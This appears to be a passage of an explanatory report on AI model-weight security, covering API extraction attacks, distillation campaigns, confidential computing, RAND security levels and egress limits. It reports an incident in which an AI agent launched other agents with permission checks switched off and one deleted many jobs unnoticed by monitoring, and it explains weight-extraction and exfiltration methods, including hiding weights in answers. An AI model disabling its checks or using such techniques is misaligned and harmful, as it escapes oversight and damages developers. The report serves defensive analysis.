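| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
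| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

One layer doesn't give a thief a working model. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size of 10,000, the last layer has a billion weights, a thousandth of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because the functions between layers aren't linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer.

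OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. However, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's API as still offering both a logit bias and the probability of the most likely token. By 2026, most commercial providers had stopped accepting logit biases and returned a probability only for the token the model chose, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

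### What newer query attacks recover

Ellis and colleagues showed that an attacker can estimate a model's size even through these restricted interfaces. Their attack, NightVision, sends prompts that mix characters such as emoji and Braille, which make the model's next token hard to predict. Asking for that token up to a million times per prompt reveals the probabilities of many tokens. The attack then counts independent responses, much as Carlini's group did. It also times the model's responses to long inputs, since a model with more layers takes longer.

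On 32 open models with up to 30 billion weights, the attack's estimate of the hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with more than three billion weights, its estimates of the number of layers and the total size were off by about half. A reasonably accurate estimate of the hidden size typically took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens. That is expensive for a rough description of the architecture, and the attack recovers no weights.

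*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) describes an attack that recovers weights using only the model's choice of tokens. It assumes that the service still accepts logit biases and always picks the highest-scoring token. Earlier attacks could find the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. For example, they couldn't distinguish scores of 30 and 28 from 29.875 and 27.875, because both pairs give the same probabilities.

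Chen and Gong found the actual scores by exploiting rounding. In the common 32-bit number format, the gap between neighbouring values doubles at every power of two. If a token's score is 30, a bias of 2 raises it to 32, where the gap doubles. If the score is 29.875, the same bias raises it only to 31.875, just below that point. With the right bias on the other token, rounding then makes a different token win in each case. The method recovers a pair of scores exactly in at most 52 queries.

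They used this method to extract the complete last layer of a small model, a grid of 512 by 64 weights, again up to a linear transformation. A service can prevent the leak by subtracting the highest score from all the others before it adds the bias. This didn't change the model's choices in their tests, so honest users probably wouldn't notice.

Published query attacks on language models still seem to recover no more than the last layer, two and a half years after the first such attack.

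### Training an imitation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest version needs only text. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely. If x is a prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

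where p is the probability that the student gives to each token. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total. When training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1. The student's weights don't become the same as the teacher's, and the two models can even have different architectures.

Limiting the scores that an API returns does little to stop copying. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model until it solved 44.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 4.0%, then treated the improved model as the secret teacher and the original as the student.

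| What the student learned from | Share of the improvement it gained | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's highest scores | 12% | About 9% |
| The teacher's complete scores | 56% | About 27% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 96% | About 43% |

The written solutions worked best, and every customer receives them. A student trained on them learns a whole chain of steps, while the score lists covered only the text of the prompts. But this was an easy case because it involved one narrow skill and a student that started out identical to the teacher. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how closely a company could imitate an entire frontier model.

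### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which is useful training material, and to grade answers during another model's training.

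The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed on 8 September with a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

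The agencies also say that the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated anything.

Some of the advisory's dates conflict with the models' release dates. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may be referring to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give for the distillation would still be wrong.

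In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

The American side accepts that distillation is a standard technique. The advisory calls it "legitimate and useful", and Anthropic notes that developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Calling the technique standard doesn't answer the American complaint, which is that the Chinese companies used false accounts and middlemen to get around regional bans and broke terms of use that forbid training competing models.

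It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Training on billions of tokens of good answers can improve a capable model a lot, but the company has to build that model first, which takes trillions of tokens.

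### Stolen and fraudulent accounts

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. A thief who finds one in leaked code or on a hacked computer can use the model from anywhere, and the customer gets the bill. The server can't tell the thief from the customer by the key alone, so it decrypts the request, runs the model and returns a readable answer as usual. (A stolen administrator's login is far more dangerous, because it may give access to the weights or their key.)

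A thief who steals an access key can use the original model at full quality, but with all its safeguards in place, and only until somebody cancels the key.

Cutting off an intruder's access may come too late if the model is dangerous enough. Security Management reported, for example, that outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model to which Anthropic was limiting access. An intruder who uses such a model for an afternoon and finds a serious flaw in widely used software still knows about the flaw after losing access.

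Distillers mostly use accounts that they or their suppliers open with false details. The advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass requests from China to American models and hide their origin. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* that companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and spread their requests across them to stay below usage limits.

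### How a distilled model compares with stolen weights

| | Stolen weights | Distilled model | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Identical to the original | Close on the skills the distiller targeted, usually weaker elsewhere | The original, with its safeguards |
| Main cost | The break-in, and chips to run the model | Queries, training, and a capable model to start from | Very little, since the customer pays |
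| Time | Hours or days to copy the file | Probably weeks or months | None |
| What the developer may notice | An unusual transfer, or nothing | Thousands to millions of requests on its own servers | Unusual activity on one account |
| Whether the developer can end it | No | Only the supply of new answers | Yes |

There seems to be no public measurement of how closely a distilled model matches a current frontier teacher across many tasks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but can sell similar models for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). His statement fits what Nie's group found, since a distiller can copy a skill closely only by collecting examples of it.

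A model's answers are cheap to buy. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic found averaged a thousand tokens each, they contained 16 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at $10 per million. SecureWorld reports that transfer stations charge only a fraction of official prices. The agencies argue that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That is fair if they mean what American developers spent to create the distilled abilities, but DeepSeek may have paid too little for the answers to change the figure much.

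Distillation is much easier to detect than a careful theft of weights, because every request passes through the developer's servers. A thief with stolen weights can run the model without contacting the developer again, but would have to steal the next model separately. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

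Kratsios also argued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as detection improves. This is probably true of their ability to keep pace with new American models, but the skills they have already learned are in their own weights, and the developers of the original models can't remove them.

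### Defences, and what they cost honest users

In their September advisory, the US agencies asked developers to treat model outputs as what Hsiao (2026) calls "an exfiltration surface" in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*. All the available measures make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

**Limits on returned scores** work well against attempts to recover weights, but do little against distillation from text. Removing the logit bias stops Carlini's attack, but some customers use biases to keep answers in a fixed format or adjust a model's style. Providers could instead let customers forbid specific tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. A milder option is to refuse requests that both use a bias and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Adding random noise to the scores also helps, but makes them less useful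 to researchers and programmers who rely on them.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests an account can make. They effectively slow a single account that sends many requests, but Anthropic's figures work out to only about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, or 11 a day over two months. A limit low enough to stop those accounts would make the service almost useless for programmers, whose coding agents can send hundreds of requests a day.

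**Account checks** make each new false identity more expensive. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers exploited those routes most often. But these programmes exist to help people with little money or an unusual need for access, so those people face the extra paperwork and delays. Developers can also look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, or groups of accounts that share payment details and send similar prompts. This bothers fewer people but requires closer analysis of customers' behaviour. The agencies also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they find. That would reveal campaigns spread over several services, but competitors would have to share information about their customers.

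**Hidden reasoning** means showing customers the final answer, perhaps with a summary, but not the model's full working. This withholds some of the most useful training material, but honest users can't check how the model reached its answer and may find mistakes harder to correct. Distillers can also try to get around it by asking the model to reconstruct its reasoning, as DeepSeek did with Claude. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move hidden reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

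**Altered answers** are the agencies' most contentious suggestion. Developers would subtly change their responses to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by making the reasoning shallower. A student model trained on these answers would learn less. But a developer will sometimes suspect the wrong people, since a company testing a new product or a researcher running a benchmark can also send thousands of similar prompts.

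Even a fairly accurate detector could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a service has ten million honest customers and 24,000 fraudulent accounts run by distillers, and its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 0.5% of the honest customers. That is 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 50,000 honest customers. If the service gives flagged accounts worse answers, those customers pay full price for them without knowing it. According to the advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most ordinary customers don't, so a distiller may well notice the change before they do.

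## Which threats do deployed systems cover, and how secure are developers now?

Companies already use confidential computing to run proprietary models, and some of them publish threat models that list the attacks they expect to stop. NVIDIA's threat model mainly covers hiding a developer's weights from the customer whose servers run them. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses much the same hardware to hide the customer's prompts from Cohere. Neither company promises to stop a well-funded attacker who can get at the hardware. The leading developers don't promise that for their own models either. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that two of them were secure against criminals but not against governments.

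### Proprietary models on a customer's servers

A bank or hospital may want to use a closed model without sending its data to the developer. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an arrangement in which the developer instead sends the encrypted model to servers that the customer or a contractor runs. NVIDIA's 2026 reference designs use either whole confidential virtual machines or containers, which are smaller software packages that a program called Kubernetes starts and moves around a cluster. Both designs specify each party's job and what that party shouldn't be able to access.

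| Party | Its job | What it shouldn't be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Choose the approved software, encrypt the model, write the key-release policy | The customer's machines, stored data and logs |
| Customer who owns the data | Decide who may use the model, what data goes in and what the logs may keep | Readable weights and their keys |
| Platform operator | Run the machines, network and storage | Readable weights, keys, the contents of protected memory |
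| Supplier of the security software | Provide the attestation tools and updates | Readable weights or production keys, unless it has taken on a role that needs them |
| Key-release authority | Keep the list of approved measurements and release keys | Administrative control of the machines |

The design removes a large and common risk by protecting the model against dishonest administrators and stolen storage. An administrator can't read the protected memory, attach a debugger to the model, or find its key in the places where virtual machines and Kubernetes normally keep secrets. A thief who copies the disks gets only ciphertext.

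NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks, compromised key-release staff, and faulty software inside the protected environment. The operator can also switch the machines off or refuse to start the model.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters more here than in a cloud, because a customer that owns the building could carry out an attack like TEE.fail. The design therefore protects well against a customer's rogue administrator who logs in remotely, but much less well against a customer that decides, as an organisation, to take the model. A contract may deter a bank from trying that. A developer that doesn't trust the customer enough to rely on a contract could insist on a third party's data centre, and in any case should not let the customer control the key service.

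The software exclusions affect both the developer and the customer. A bug in the developer's program can expose the weights, while a malicious program could send the customer's data to the developer. NVIDIA expects the two sides to agree on signed files, approved measurements and permitted network connections without reading all of each other's source code. The customer controls those connections, which gives it some protection against a malicious program. For sensitive uses, NVIDIA suggests they may still want a source review, an outside audit or reproducible builds.

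### Cohere's service protects the prompts

Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which each customer gets dedicated servers with confidential computing. The customer's software checks the attestation and then encrypts each request with a key that the TEE generated. The request stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE, so neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud provider can read it on the way.

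This promise covers prompts and responses, and Cohere makes no comparable promise about its weights. The hardware probably protects the weights too while the model is running, because they share the protected memory with the prompts. But Cohere doesn't explain how it stores the weights, who holds their key, or whether an employee could copy them before they reach the TEE. The omission is reasonable in a document for customers, who have no stake in Cohere's trade secrets, but it means that a phrase like "not even the operator can see inside" is poor evidence that a service protects its model.

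Cohere's customers still have to trust the makers of the processors and GPUs, Intel's attestation service, the process that builds the software, and the software itself. Much of that software is open source, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. Some of the firmware is closed source, and attestation can only confirm that it is a genuine, known version.

Cohere lists four remaining risks: side channels, attacks that need "deep physical access", outages, and traffic patterns, which reveal when a customer sends a request and how large it is. Its examples of deep physical access are measuring a chip's power use and probing inside it. TEE.fail instead tapped the connection to an ordinary memory module, so it isn't clear whether Cohere means its service to withstand such an attack. It would be safer for customers to assume that it doesn't, since the service depends on the same Intel and AMD memory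 encryption that TEE.fail exploited.

### RAND's five levels

A product's threat model covers only that product, but a thief can also target the developer's laptops, backups, research clusters or staff. RAND tried to cover the whole organisation in its 2024 framework. It collected 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery, break-ins and tampered hardware, and estimated how feasible each would be for five categories of attacker. Each category has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when it can probably stop those attackers.

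| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limits of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
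| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The estimates come from expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and included an attack method if somebody had used it successfully or enough of the experts vouched for it. The feasibility scores are rounded averages, and most experts scored fewer than half of the methods. RAND also treats the categories as points on a continuous scale, so a developer "just below SL3" may be hard to distinguish from one just above it, although the gap between SL3 and SL5 is very large.

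At the two highest levels, RAND expects developers to use confidential computing for inference, with stricter requirements than the products above meet. The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. It must also generate the key that protects the weights and never release it. The TEE may run only approved, audited and signed code, which can output the model's answers but not the weights or the key.

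NVIDIA's reference designs don't meet the first two conditions by themselves, because they don't cover physical attacks and they rely on a service outside the TEE to supply the key. A developer could address the first gap with guards and regular hardware inspections, and the second by running the key service in its own TEE. SL5 would still require more. RAND's longer-term proposals include completely isolated networks for working with the weights, physical limits on how fast data can leave those networks, and special hardware that holds a model and only lets people send it queries.

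RAND has since extended the framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal these and defines five levels for protecting them, which sit alongside the weight levels rather than replacing them. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The methods are harder to guard because they are also in people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. The experts consulted thought even the weakest attackers could exploit human weaknesses like this.

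RAND's categories of attacker may also be becoming outdated, because they are defined by people, time and money, and AI tools let a small team do more with each. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. By headcount, they would belong near the bottom of RAND's scale. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reported that they did this as part of a bug-hunting programme, and neither account mentions any access to weights.

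### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying that they were "not even fully" at that level, which is well below what a developer needs against a country like China.

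Other outlets, including ynet in Israel (*חשש בארה"ב*, 2026), repeated the story, but all relied on the same report. Reuters could not verify it independently, and the assessments don't seem to be public.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to treat the exact rating with caution, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as undisclosed controls.

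Anthropic also agrees with the main conclusion. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on weight security, which a security blogger summarises in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. It says no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

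Those protections follow Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes the company's policy, which covers ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking but excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a foreign state. RAND's third category includes insiders more generally. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3, which may partly explain the reported rating.

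Whether Anthropic meets even its own standard is disputed. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and the same post argues that such teams at Amazon or Google, whose data centres hold Claude's weights, could extract the weights without much difficulty. It concedes that either company would take a great business risk by trying. The argument depends on how much access cloud staff have, which outsiders can't check. It still illustrates why developers want confidential computing in rented data centres, where the owner of the machines may also be a competitor.

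ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Two people must approve access to them, and computers run only programs on an approved list. Staff sign in with physical security keys, and those with powerful cloud permissions must sign in again every hour. The list also includes limits on outgoing data. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version, without identifying the six. Keeping such details from attackers makes sense, but it leaves readers with a list of controls and little idea of how well each one works.

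One incident in the same report suggests coverage is uneven. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's automated monitoring covered none of this, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an agent that copied something might have gone unnoticed for longer. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

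Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding data centres, some run by companies with weaker security than others. Attackers gain from better AI faster than Anthropic's defences improve. And when a developer makes it harder to distill its models or open false accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

Both companies have been strengthening their defences against spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays an earlier *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. It said in a filing to the US financial regulator that people had targeted it by applying for jobs under false identities,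 and that it expected this to continue. These measures address the insiders that ASL-3 leaves out, but neither company has published enough for others to judge how much the measures help.

### Limits on outgoing data

Most of the protections in this reference try to keep a thief from getting readable weights. A limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, still helps if that fails. An insider with a fully decrypted model still has to get it out of the building, and the limit works in the same way whatever the file contains. If the file has S bytes and the thief can send r bits a second, the theft takes

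$$t = \frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The table applies this to a 1 TB model and to its 4-bit copy of about 560 GB.

| What the thief can use | 1 TB model | 560 GB copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 250 kilobits per second | About a year | 7 months |
| 1,000 servers at 250 kilobits per second each | 9 hours | 5 hours |

A strict limit is practical because a language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A server that writes 8,000 tokens a second sends out about 250 kilobits a second, at roughly four bytes per token. The limit has to be on a separate device, such as a router, because an intruder who controls the server could remove a limit in its software.

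A limit on how fast data can leave only delays the theft of a model's weights, so someone has to notice the theft before it finishes. Compressing the weights shortens the delay, unless the thief has only ciphertext, which doesn't compress.

A patient thief may try to avoid notice by copying the model slowly. Someone who uses only 2.5% of a ten-megabit connection would need about a year to copy the terabyte, and might never trigger an alarm designed to detect sudden bursts of traffic. Tracking the total data each machine sends to each destination over several months would catch this more reliably. The delay itself also helps the developer somewhat, because a model loses much of its commercial value in a year.

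In the more worrying case in the table's last row, a thief controls all thousand servers, each of which holds the same model. The thief can take a different gigabyte from each server and have the whole model by the end of a working day, without any server exceeding its limit. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the fleet's combined traffic, which is harder to set because legitimate traffic rises and falls with demand.

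A thief could even hide the weights in the model's answers. Software that has taken over a server could choose between two equally suitable words, using one for a 0 and the other for a 1. At one hidden bit per token, a 1 TB model would take eight trillion tokens. The thief would have to receive those tokens as a customer, which would cost $80 million at $10 per million tokens. A criminal group is unlikely to pay that, but it is within the budget RAND assumes for a state's top-priority operations. Such a customer would also stand out, unless the thief spread the requests over many accounts.

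Any practical limit on bandwidth still lets small secrets out. At ten megabits a second, a 200 MB adapter takes under three minutes to send, and a description of a training method takes almost no time. The developer also has to exempt some of its own transfers, because it must send the full model to each new data centre it starts using. An attacker who can use that connection can bypass the limit.

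In May 2025, Anthropic listed egress limits among its ASL-3 security measures, which it described as protection against non-state attackers. Its August 2026 list also includes egress limits. The company doesn't seem to have published the rate it allows, which connections the limit covers, or how it treats the combined traffic of many servers. A thief could use those details to stay just below the threshold, so Anthropic has good reason to withhold them from the public, but an independent assessor would need to see them.

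### The dispute over cost

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She pointed to the gap between what the companies say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on security. The argument for a legal duty is that a developer pays for all of its security but would bear only part of the harm from a theft. If someone used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the damage. A company acting in its own interest will therefore tend to spend too little.

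The companies reply that they are already spending heavily. Anthropic says it is investing to reach the standard it doesn't yet meet, and OpenAI told the newspaper in November that it treats protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance".

Even the critics accept that better security would slow the companies down. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. All three measures could delay new models. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, estimates that reaching SL5 would take perhaps five years of research and massive investment.

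Slower serving is the smaller part of this. On well-configured current hardware, confidential computing usually reduces a server's output by a few per cent. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models, a 3% loss would cost about $300 million a year, which is a large but affordable expense. Egress limits barely affect a service that sends only text, but they are harder to apply to models that produce video, or to agents that upload files and work on other people's computers.

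Full isolation would be a bigger problem. RAND acknowledges that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. A developer could more easily isolate a new model that only its own staff use. That would still be valuable, since a company's strongest models are often ones it hasn't released.

Access restrictions would affect researchers most. They copy checkpoints, compare versions and inspect individual weights, sometimes dozens of times a day, and safety researchers do this as much as anyone. Requiring two people to approve each access could make a five-minute check take an afternoon. RAND argues that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file, so a developer can offer tools that run experiments on the weights without letting anyone copy them. This seems right for routine work but is less convincing for new kinds of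 research, because somebody has to build and check a tool for each kind first.

Protecting research methods would be even more disruptive. At the top two levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe shielded rooms, government-style background checks, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to change how a company operates and think some may be impossible without government help. AI companies compete for researchers who are used to publishing and talking freely, and some of these researchers would probably leave.

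Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and lend its own security experts. That would help with the attackers that companies understand least. A private security team can study criminal groups from public reports, but it has little way of knowing which unpublished flaws a foreign intelligence agency is using.

A legal duty would need a test that a company could pass or fail. RAND's levels were not written as a pass-or-fail test, and a rating based on expert judgement would be easy to challenge in court. An assessor would also need access to the company's internal systems, including the details that Anthropic left out of its public report. If companies had to provide that access, they could no longer object, as Anthropic did in December, that the people rating their security had not seen their systems.
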